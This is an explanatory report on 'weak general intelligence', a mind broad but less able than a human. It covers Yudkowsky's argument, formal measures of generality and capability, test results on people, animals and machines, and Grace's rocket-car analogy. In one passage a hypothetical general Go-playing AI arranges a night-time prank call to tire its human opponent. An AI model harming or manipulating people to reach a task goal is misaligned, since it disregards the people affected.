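# Weak General Intelligence: Could a Broad but Less Than Human AI Come First?

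## What would a general intelligence weaker than a human be?

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones that neither evolution nor an engineer prepared the mind for. Humans are the usual example, because most people can learn algebra and how to drive, though no one is born knowing either. A weak general intelligence would have that kind of breadth but less overall ability than an ordinary person. Whether such a mind is possible matters mostly to people who study artificial intelligence (AI), because many of them treat "general" and "human-level" as the same milestone. If a mind can have this breadth without human-level ability, a machine could become general well before it matched a person.

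LessWrong's *general intelligence* states the idea clearly. This encyclopedia entry was first published on Arbital, a website that was meant to succeed Wikipedia but was abandoned by its makers in 2017. LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long interest in AI risk, imported Arbital's public pages in early 2025 (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). The entry's author was almost certainly Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. LessWrong includes it in *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a selection of pages from about 2015 to 2017, and several of its sentences recur almost word for word in his companion entry, *Artificial General Intelligence*. An example about the Go champion Lee Sedol suggests that the entry was written in 2016 or later.

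Yudkowsky explains general intelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb inside to strengthen it. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet they learn far more kinds of things. They worked out special relativity and built skyscrapers without an instinct for either. Human brains seem to have some set of factors, absent from chimpanzee brains, that together produce a central ability to learn new domains. Yudkowsky calls this ability general intelligence.

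General intelligence in this sense differs from IQ. Psychologists who study IQ want to know why some people do better than others across many tests, while Yudkowsky wants to know what separates people from chimpanzees. In the entry's analogy, someone trying to build the first aeroplane should study how birds stay up at all, because ranking pigeons by how well they fly would teach them little.

### The argument, step by step

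1. We know of one species with this breadth. People therefore tend to identify the breadth with humanity, and then with the level at which humans happen to perform.
2. One species cannot show that breadth and that level of performance always go together. Human brains are all variations on a single design, and a mind of a very different design might combine the two differently.
3. The human level probably includes extras. Natural selection produced humans in small increments from earlier hominids, so a typical person also has specialised abilities for walking, running, throwing stones and outwitting other people. Human performance is the sum of these and of whatever general intelligence strictly needs.
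4. A mind could have what general intelligence needs and lack some of the extras. It would be weaker than a human brain and still far more general than a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky adds that such a mind need not be like a disabled human and might take a form nobody has seen or imagined.

The entry qualifies its conclusion with the words "for all we know at this point", so the conclusion is only a possibility. The entry contains no forecast that anyone will build such a mind, that it would arrive before human-level AI, or that it would stay weak for long.

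Read as an objection to generalising from a single case, the argument is hard to fault, because one case is poor evidence about every possible design. It gives much less reason to expect weak general minds, because its third step treats the specialised abilities as extras that a designer could leave out. Elsewhere in the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky says that people write computer programs using the visual and auditory cortex because they have nothing better suited to the task. If human reasoning relies this heavily on older, specialised abilities, removing them might make a mind narrower as well as weaker. An engineer could supply substitutes, but the result would no longer be a human mind with a few parts missing, and the argument gives no way to estimate how strong it would be.

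### Three ways of being weaker

"Weaker than a human" can describe at least three conditions, and they have different remedies.

A mind might learn more slowly, needing more examples or practice to reach a given skill. Researchers call this low sample efficiency. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the obvious case, since they train on vast amounts of text while a child picks up a concept from a few encounters. Whether slow learning makes a mind less intelligent is in dispute. Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that it need not, because a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi replied in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article by the philosophy news site Daily Nous. She argued that the gap in data between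 an infant and a language model is so large that the two must be doing different things, the infant recognising a pattern and the model relying on sheer quantity. The chess comparison works for a finished skill in a game with fixed rules, but it works less well for general intelligence, which is a capacity to learn, because a slow learner will do badly in any new domain where examples are scarce.

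A mind might instead be weaker because it knows less. Adults ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as adults today, but they could not have followed a school physics lesson without years of preparation. Teaching fixes this kind of weakness, so a general AI that could read and lacked only knowledge might not stay weak for long.

A mind might instead handle only simpler problems. Such a system could make real progress in cookery, contract law, carpentry or algebra, but would never get much beyond a beginner's course in any of them, however long it studied. Of the three conditions, this is the hardest to fix and best fits the phrase "weak general intelligence", because the limit is in the mind itself rather than in what it has encountered so far.

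Yudkowsky's example does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. A mind without inborn support for outwitting rivals might learn to do it slowly, from experience, or might never become good at it. A system can also be weak in one respect and strong in another. For example, a language model has absorbed more text than any person could read in a lifetime, but it needed all that text to learn what it learned.

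That mixture makes any verdict about "overall" ability a matter of judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that giving a system one score for general intelligence requires someone to divide mental tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. They add that another division with other weights will be about as plausible and may give a very different score. This objection is strong when a system is far above people at some things and far below them at others, but much weaker when a system does worse than ordinary people at nearly everything, since almost any weighting would rank that system lower. Formal measures of breadth and strength are attempts to improve on such judgements.

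### How broad is "general"?

The word "general" needs a threshold too, and writers use two.

Yudkowsky counts a mind as general if it can learn a significantly wider range of things than a chimpanzee can. We can call this threshold the chimpanzee bar. Humans are the only living animals that meet it, more or less by definition. Extinct relatives of ours such as *Homo erectus* may have met it too, but we can't test them.

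Chilson and Schwitzgebel set a lower bar. They suggest that general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. This makes it a matter of degree, and they say apes presumably have it, "despite being bad at spelling". They also discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider, who counts many beings as general intelligences because they combine information across senses and topics and respond flexibly to new situations. By this standard, which this report calls the any-breadth bar, any real degree of breadth is enough.

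Weak general intelligence is already common by the any-breadth bar, because apes have general intelligence that is weaker than a person's. Whether AI will pass through a similar stage remains open. By the chimpanzee bar, weak general intelligence would be a kind of mind that nobody had observed when Yudkowsky wrote, and machines are the only candidates anyone can examine. A crow that solves an unfamiliar puzzle is therefore good evidence of weak general intelligence by the any-breadth bar, but almost none by the chimpanzee bar. Arguments about whether animals have general intelligence often go wrong because the two sides use different thresholds.

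Neither bar requires perfection. People find walking easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler task, and there are some problems that no general mind can solve. Yudkowsky describes constructing one by running a long random string of characters through a scrambling function that nobody can reverse, then asking which string went in. A tiny program that contains the string can answer at once, but no other agent of any size can, unless it looks inside the program or tricks it into revealing the string.

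### Narrow AI, human-level AI and AGI

A narrow AI works in only one or a few domains, however well it performs in them. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, planned only among legal moves on the board. The LessWrong entry contrasts it with a general AI that has the same aim. The general AI might learn that its opponent is a person, that people play worse when they are short of sleep, that a ringing telephone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It might then arrange a prank call the night before the match. AlphaGo could not have done this because it had no model of telephones or people and no way to acquire one. The example also shows that breadth differs from strength, since a weak general AI might think of the call and still play Go poorly.

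Human-level AI is a standard of performance. *human level ai*, a page first published in 2014 by the research group AI Impacts, defines it as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and notes that the concept has several variants. Taken strictly, this is a severe test, because "everything a human can do" includes what only a few gifted people can do. A more modest version, and a fairer one to compare with a weak general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches an ordinary person on most cognitive tasks.

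Several current definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require human-level ability. A 2025 Google DeepMind statement, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, describes AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Chen and colleagues start from a similar definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Both definitions rule out an AGI weaker than a human, so no experiment could find one.

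Other definitions leave open whether a general intelligence could be weaker than a human. Yudkowsky defines AGI as a machine with some form of the broad learning ability that distinguishes people from chimpanzees, without specifying how well the machine must perform. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, regards AGI as an abstract concept with no essential link to human characteristics. An older definition, which the Alignment Forum quotes from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures intelligence by an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without reference to humans.

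A few writers set the standard for general intelligence above human ability. Like Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects to using "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, but his reason, given in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, is that humans are not general intelligences. If he is right about what "general" means, a general intelligence weaker than a human is close to impossible, because generality would require more ability than people have.

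Whether a machine less capable than a human counts as AGI depends on the definition. A machine that could learn any school subject, but only to the standard of an average ten-year-old, would be AGI by Yudkowsky's definition but not by DeepMind's or Yampolskiy's. By Yampolskiy's definition, no human is generally intelligent either.

Researchers have good reasons to tie AGI to people. Goertzel grants that they favour "human-level" AGI because it gives them a concrete target and makes testing and comparison easier. But writers then use the term in inconsistent ways. Chen and colleagues, who conclude that AGI has already arrived, define it by human tasks and then reject the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, found this puzzling. A disembodied alien might well be intelligent, but it would fail Chen and colleagues' own definition if the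 human tasks include ones that need motor control. The objection seems right, and it shows how unclear the label "AGI" is. "Weak general intelligence" at least describes breadth and level of ability separately.

Whether such a stage exists, and how long it lasts, bears on how fast takeoff would be, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) drew on data from Katja Grace showing that computers in many fields took decades to improve from mediocre human performance to genius level, though these were mostly narrow systems. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that there is no reason for a general AI to stall at the human level, and that its makers would probably train it past that point before they noticed. If general AI stays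 weak for years, people can watch it fail while they are still able to correct it, but if the stage lasts only a few weeks of training, they may see no failures worth learning from. Even a long weak stage gives useful warning only if strong systems fail in ways that weak ones already have.

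## Can breadth of intelligence be measured apart from its strength?

Ordinary intelligence tests are a poor way to find a mind that is broad but weak. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He explained this by a common statistical factor, which psychologists call g. This factor shows how closely scores move together across a group, and a group with a strong g factor can still include a few extreme specialists. Test designers also throw out the easy questions that would show whether a weak mind is broad, because questions that everyone gets right do not help to rank people.

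A better approach may be to check whether a system fails only on tasks above a certain level of difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, point out that nobody would call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers. An ordinary calculator does seem general at multiplication, although it fails on every number too long for its display. Both calculators fail on infinitely many multiplications, but only the even-number calculator fails on easy ones.

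In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure the breadth of intelligence separately from its strength. They asked whether a system could be general without being very intelligent, like an assistant that can only do "a wide range of simple things". They consider an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

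### How the measure works

The tester first gives every task a difficulty, h, such as the size of a maze or the number of items to remember, and then works out the share of tasks the agent gets right at each difficulty. A plot of these shares against difficulty is called the agent characteristic curve, ψ(h). For most agents, the curve falls as difficulty increases.

Capability is the area under that curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. It has the same units as difficulty, so an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 7 and nothing harder has a capability of 7.

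Generality depends on where the agent's successes lie on the difficulty scale. The quantity M = ∫hψ(h)dh sums the successes, weighted by difficulty, so it grows when the same number of successes moves towards the hard end. For a given capability Ψ, M is smallest when the successes fill the easy end completely, and it then equals Ψ²/2. Spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), measures how far the agent is from this minimum, and generality is 1/S. If the agent succeeds completely up to some difficulty and fails completely beyond it, spread is zero and generality is infinite.

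Here are four imaginary agents on a test whose difficulties run from 0 to 10.

| Agent | What it solves | Ψ | M | S | 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 2, nothing beyond | 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| B | A fifth of the tasks at every difficulty | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.25 |
| C | Everything up to 8, nothing beyond | 8 | 32 | 0 | infinite |
| D | Everything from 8 to 10, nothing easier | 2 | 18 | 5.7 | 0.18 |

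For agent B, M is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so S = √(20 − 4) = 4. If the test has equally many tasks at each difficulty, A, B and D all average 20 per cent, so their average marks alone cannot distinguish them. A and C are equally general, although C is four times as capable. A is the weak general intelligence, because it can do any task on the test that is easy.

Real agents' success rates rarely drop suddenly as difficulty rises. An agent whose success rate falls evenly from 100 per cent at difficulty 0 to zero at difficulty 4 also has a capability of 2, with a spread of about 1.2. Because the largest possible spread depends on capability and on the range of the test, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised scale from −1 to +1, as do the results below. On this scale, A and C score +1, and D scores −1. B scores 0, as does any agent whose success is unrelated to difficulty.

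High generality makes an agent predictable. If a fully general agent solves one task, it will solve every easier one, and a more capable general agent will solve everything a less capable one can. The 2021 paper also gives a reason to expect generality in agents with few resources. Easy tasks take less effort, so such an agent succeeds at the most tasks by doing the easy ones first. This argument assumes all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarding. The researchers acknowledge that real environments often break this assumption and push agents to specialise, as a bee's environment does.

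Small changes to the formula can undo the separation between breadth and strength. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that language models should be evaluated for generality instead of intelligence. They adopt the 2021 measure but define spread as the variance in difficulty among an agent's successes. This gives A a spread of 0.8, B 4.1 and C 6.5. C, which solves everything up to difficulty 8, then counts as less general than B, which fails four tasks out of five at every level. Their version lowers an agent's generality simply because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty.

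### What the tests found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on people, animals and machines.

In the largest test of individual people, 496 participants attempted 23 mazes. Each maze was a lattice, and the aim was to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The researchers based difficulty on the size of the maze, the density of the dots and the number of steps. Average generality was 0.31, and its correlation with capability was only 0.03, so the best solvers were neither more nor less general than the others. About 13 per cent of participants scored below zero because they failed more often on easy mazes than on hard ones. The researchers suggest that some of these people used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as always heading for the nearest gain, though with 23 mazes each, some of the negative scores must be due to luck. A standard factor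 analysis of the same results found no dominant factor, with none explaining more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, but it could not have shown that some individuals were highly general.

The letter-series test shows most clearly that breadth and strength can differ. Forty-eight people and 12 computer programs had to continue a sequence of letters or fill a gap in one. The researchers measured the difficulty of each series with Levin's Kt, which combines the length of a program that can generate the series with the time the program takes to run. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored between 11 and 12 on capability, among the highest of all entrants, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series based on arithmetic progressions and missed easy ones that followed other rules. The paper compares one of these programs with a person who was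 less capable but more general. Another program, MagicHaskeller, which infers short programs from examples and was not made for this test, scored near the middle of the human group on both measures.

Even here, stronger solvers tended to be somewhat more general. The correlation between strength and generality was 0.32 across people and programs together and 0.36 among the people alone.

Object recognition gave a very different result. Subjects saw a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures matched it. The data came from 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks from before 2021. The correlation between generality and capability was 0.92, and humans came first on both. This is limited evidence that breadth and strength go together, because the researchers had only pooled results for the people and for the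 macaques, which left eight data points. The range of difficulties was also narrow. A group that does well on such a test solves nearly everything in it, which makes its curve look steep, and the researchers say that the design itself may have caused the correlation. Independently of that correlation, people and macaques stayed above 60 per cent on all the easiest pictures, and none of the networks did.

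The fourth test used ten rats. On each trial a rat had to tell a new odour from one it had already met, with up to 72 odours in a session, and difficulty was the number of odours to remember. A rat with a fixed memory capacity should do well until its memory is full and badly afterwards. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves instead, and average generality was 0.28. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that a fixed memory capacity explains how rats do the task. The word "generality" can mislead here, because a rat that chose correctly nine times out of ten at every load would get a normalised score of zero. A low score could mean that the rats were unreliable at every load, or that the number of odours has little to do with what makes the task hard for a rat.

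Most of the other data sets resemble the mazes. They include chess programs, video-game players, 53 orangutans solving physical puzzles, and a set of tests given to humans, chimpanzees and orangutans. In all of these, the correlation between generality and capability was between −0.17 and 0.32. Spearman had proposed that g is weaker in more able groups. The researchers looked for a similar effect, in which more capable agents are less general, and found almost no sign of it. In a test based on simple reward-seeking tasks, learning programs had about the same capability as people but higher generality.

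Most of these experiments show only that breadth and strength can differ within one kind of problem, which is a narrower claim than the one about weak general minds. Someone who can solve every easy maze is general at mazes, but may not be able to learn contract law. The primate tests come closer because they include both physical and social problems, but they still cover far less than "many domains" suggests. The experiments also measured what the subjects could already do, not their ability to learn, which is what Yudkowsky means by general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that their method could be applied to learning if testers graded tasks by how much help and practice a learner gets, but they leave that for future research.

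### Measures that end in a single number

Most other formal measures combine breadth and strength. The best-known comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who turned their definition of intelligence as success "in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes actions and returns observations and rewards. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program.

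Breadth matters a great deal in this formula. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the learner repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can learn a little in almost any environment that has some regularity. Deep Blue would fail outside chess, so the learner scores higher. The learner is a good example of a weak general agent, if "general" only requires meeting the any-breadth bar.

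However, the score cannot show that this is the reason. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets full reward in the first and nothing in the others has a universal intelligence of 1/2, and so does a generalist that gets four-sevenths of the reward in all three.

The weights cause further problems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer. An agent could become far better at complicated problems with almost no change in its score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Changing the language usually alters K by at most a constant, which is harmless for many purposes, but a shift of ten bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

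Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, there is a language in which its score comes as close as you like to the maximum. There is also one in which AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score in the original scheme, scores close to the minimum. Their construction gives most of the weight to a world that permanently stops giving rewards as soon as the agent departs from a chosen way of behaving, so an agent that already behaves that way scores very highly. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural choice of language.

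Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that developers can buy skill by building knowledge into a system or by giving it more training data. OpenAI's program Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills:

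I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The sum runs over the courses of training, C, that bring the system up to the required skill, θ, and weights each by its probability, P(C). ω is the value the evaluator places on the task. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a good solution that the system could not get from what it started with and the simplest solution to its training examples. P on its own is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system already contained. E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If a fast learner needs ten steps to grasp the point and a slow one needs a hundred, E covers ten steps for the first and a hundred for the second.

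Of these measures, only this one is built to detect slow learning, the first of the three weaknesses described earlier. It gives a slow learner a lower score than a fast one even if the two end up equally skilled.

Chollet also treats breadth separately, calling the set of tasks that a system can learn to a sufficient standard its scope. He considers general intelligence a matter of degree within some scope. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all minds on one universal scale, partly because he thinks humans are specialists themselves. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet instead proposes comparing machines with people on a chosen range of human tasks.

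The final score is still an average over the chosen tasks. A system that scores 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest gets the same final score as one that scores 1 on all of them. Telling whether a low scorer is narrow or merely weak requires looking at its scores on the separate tasks. Chollet's quantities, like K, also depend on shortest programs, so they guide the design of tests but do not replace them. The same paper introduced one such test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC.

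A more recent proposal deals directly with averages. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had scored AI systems in ten domains taken from research on human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory and vision, and had used the mean as an overall score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mean allows brilliance in one domain to make up for helplessness in another. He replaces it with a family of means that have an adjustable exponent, p:

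AGI(p) = (average of each domain score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. A system that scores 50 in each of two domains and one that scores 90 and 10 both have an ordinary mean of 50. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the first system still scores 50 but the second scores 30. At p = −1, the second scores 18. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27 per cent to 7 per cent. GPT-5 falls from 58 per cent to 24 per cent, largely because it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

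Suppose a third system scored 20 in all ten domains. It would get 20 for every value of p and 20 overall, close to GPT-5's 24, even though it is evenly weak and GPT-5 is strong with gaps. The overall scores don't show this difference, but the curves do, because the third system's is low and flat while GPT-5's starts high and drops steeply. Fourati recommends publishing the ordinary mean beside the stricter figure, and a reader who has both can separate breadth from strength fairly well.

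The stricter figure is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, a single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a floor of one in a million. If the floor were one per cent instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 40 with no change in the system. Second, the case for penalising gaps heavily is partly based on humans, whose abilities depend heavily on one another. A machine may be able to work around a gap in ways a person cannot. For example, a program that cannot store memories can keep notes in a file, and how much the gap matters then depends on how well it uses them.

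### Who decides what is difficult?

All these results depend on which tasks the tester chooses, and the 2021 measure also depends on how the tester ranks them by difficulty.

Agent B, which solves a fifth of the tasks at every difficulty, shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Suppose the test covers five subjects and B has completely mastered one of them. B would count as perfectly general if the tester dropped the other four subjects, but would solve nothing if the tester dropped the one it knows. Counting tasks does not help much. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that grades generality by the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. This avoids the need for a difficulty scale, but someone still has to draw up the list of tasks.

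B might instead know something about all five subjects and get each question right one time in five, which would produce the same curve. Current AI systems show both patterns. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short questions that most people find easy, and repeated each question six times. They required a model to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The first kind of failure is a gap in breadth and the second is unreliability, but a single measure of spread mixes them.

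A deeper problem is that the results can depend on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to other species. On that scale, more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. The most general program, a kind of decision tree, was a small-scale example of a weak generalist. Its capability was 0.53, well below the 0.80 of the most capable program, a neural network. The researchers then measured difficulty by how many yes-or-no conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. For the same flowers and programs, the correlation changed to 0.11, and different programs came out as the most general and the most capable.

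A perfectly general agent solves every task up to a certain difficulty, and stretching the difficulty scale doesn't change this as long as the tasks stay in the same order. Changing the order can, because any agent becomes perfectly general if the tester ranks the tasks that agent can solve as the easiest. For the measure to be meaningful, the ranking must not depend on the agent's own results.

One way to define a task's difficulty is by how other agents perform, so that a task is easy if most of them can do it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warned that indicators drawn from a group may change when the group does. This is a practical worry with machines, because anyone can add a thousand copies of an unusual specialist to the group and leave the ordinary agents in the minority.

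People are the obvious group to use, but they may not find the same things easy as machines do. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions, with 76 per cent correct, and best on visual ones, with 84 per cent. The models did best in mathematics, with 98 per cent, and worst in vision, with 83 per cent. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects in a picture, but the models did not.

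That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. The question writers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. A logic puzzle that a strong model gets wrong is likely to be tricky for people too, while a model can get even a straightforward counting question wrong. The people and the models also answered different sets of questions, and nearly all the questions were simple. If the questions ranged from basic sums to research mathematics, the order of difficulty would surely be much more similar for people and models. But a weak general intelligence would have to show its breadth on the easy questions, where the two orders differ greatly.

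A scale based on human difficulty is therefore biased against weak general AIs. Suppose a machine can do every task up to a modest level of difficulty for machines of its design. If a tester ranked the tasks by human difficulty, the machine's successes would be scattered and it would look like agent B. The tester would report that the machine was narrow and erratic, when the tasks that are hard for it are just different from the ones that are hard for people.

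Measuring difficulty from the task itself avoids this, at least in principle. Levin's Kt doesn't require a group of test-takers, and in the letter-series test it predicted fairly well which problems people would find hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible. But the effort a task takes depends on who or what is doing it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers overloads a person's working memory but is trivial for a calculator, so a scale based on the number of steps would suit only one of them.

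Another answer is to measure ability on several scales instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates each task on 18 kinds of demand and gives a model a characteristic curve and an ability score for each kind. Neither depends on how other models did. The method suits a system that is strong in some ways and weak in others, and it can predict how the system will do on new tasks. Breadth then means having similar levels of all 18 abilities, which a tester can judge only if equal scores on different scales represent equal ability.

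## Why might a weak general mind not resemble an impaired human?

Yudkowsky warned that a broad but weak mind might not resemble a person with a severe intellectual disability. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gave a fuller reason to doubt the resemblance while writing about the speed of AI progress.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace argued that two brains can share a design while one is a much better copy of it. She was responding to the argument, which she called superficially plausible, that the human range must be a narrow band of possible intelligence because the brains of the least and most able people are almost identical. If so, AI should cross that range almost at once, without spending years as an employable but limited worker.

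### The yard of rocket cars

Suppose you own a yard of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can drive at a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. You are also building a car yourself, which is still slower than any of them. Because the rocket cars are so similar, you expect that once yours reaches two miles per hour, it will soon reach hundreds.

If your car can keep up with a rocket car that crawls because its fuel tank is broken, you will be disappointed if you expect yours to soon be as fast as a working one. The broken rocket car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, and you know how to mend it, but your car lacks that design. Grace estimates that the repair would take roughly an afternoon of tinkering, while the design work would take two centuries. She adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet when AI passed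 the level of a dead human years ago, nobody took this as a sign that it was about to pass living humans.

Grace's cars, originally used to make a point about forecasting, also show why equally weak minds could be very different. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank still has its steering and brakes, while a home-made car that goes just as slowly may have neither. Many people with severe intellectual disabilities can recognise their family, find their way around the house and tell when someone is angry, because human brains develop these abilities without much teaching. A weak AI has only what its makers built in and what it picked up in training, so it might lack all three abilities and still be good at algebra.

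Readers raised several objections in the comments, including that a dead brain differs from a living one in the most important respect, because no electrical impulses move through it. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains can look alike and still differ in ways that matter. Her reply is fair, but it weakens the example, since people who argue from the similarity of human brains mean working ones.

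The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is the best that anyone has managed to build. With so much effort going into the field, it would be strange if researchers had a good design but only broken, easily fixed examples of it.

This reply has held up less well, because a machine can also be weak just from being small. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider describes how OpenAI's language models went from writing somewhat coherent sentences with GPT-2 to scoring highly on standardised exams with GPT-4. She attributes several such advances to simply making the systems larger. A weak model may therefore be like a car with a sound design and a small engine. Its makers could improve it much faster than Grace's comparison suggests, but there would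 still be no particular reason for it to resemble a broken rocket car.

Another reader thought animals gave a reason to expect rapid progress. This reader doubted that evolution had strongly favoured intelligence between the first mammals and humans, and so thought human brains probably use much the same methods as other mammals' brains. They guessed that among 10,000 chimpanzees, at least one would do as well as a person with an IQ of 70 on Raven's matrices, a test that uses patterns of shapes. If so, an AI that could see as well as a mammal might be most of the way to exceeding humans.

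Grace accepted part of this, agreeing that if evolution had not pushed hard for intelligence, the best chimpanzee should be fairly close to the best human, because that gap comes from improvements in design. But the distance from a chimpanzee to Einstein could still be long if people vary widely. The reader also suspected that general intelligence is of little use until it is near the human level. Grace answered that animals should then have either a lot of it or none, as with flight, but they seem to be spread along a range. Much of this exchange was guesswork, and the reader admitted to low confidence. It is still useful because it separates the distance between two designs from the variation among individuals that share a design.

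### Do harmful mutations explain the spread?

Grace's second argument uses genetic mutations to explain why some people would be less mentally capable than others. Each generation carries new mutations, some of them harmful. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but new ones keep arising, so the population always has some. Geneticists call this equilibrium mutation-selection balance.

If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, the size of that variation depends on how often the mutations occur, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them. None of these factors determines how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would differ in ability whether improving the design was easy or almost impossible. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but this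 does not mean that adding a random piece would make it better. Grace allows that the variation would be informative about the difficulty of design in one case, if the harm from a typical mutation closely matched the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

*The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes a similar hypothesis from genetics. Lars Penke and colleagues suggested that intelligence depends on so many places in the genome that it is a large target for mutations. Selection could then favour intelligence for a very long time without making everyone equally intelligent.

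The evidence partly supports this idea. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, studied about 20,000 people in Scotland, many of them related. Common genetic variants accounted for about 23 per cent of the differences in general intelligence. Variants that relatives share, but that standard methods miss in unrelated people, accounted for another 31 per cent. Many of these are probably rare, as expected if selection keeps removing them, and the researchers called their result consistent with mutation-selection balance. However, they could not count harmful mutations directly.

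Later work that read people's DNA in more detail suggests a smaller role for rare variants. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* analyzed the whole genomes of 347,630 people and found that rare variants accounted for about a fifth of the heritability estimated from families. That figure is an average across 34 traits and diseases, so the share for intelligence could be higher or lower.

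*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) reports on 6,495 British children. Those with a larger number of rare, damaging genetic variants tended to have lower IQs. At age four, the link between IQ and the most disruptive variants was 3.9 times as strong near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top, but by age 16 the researchers could no longer detect a difference. Even at age four, the rare variants they counted explained only 1.4 per cent of the variation in IQ.

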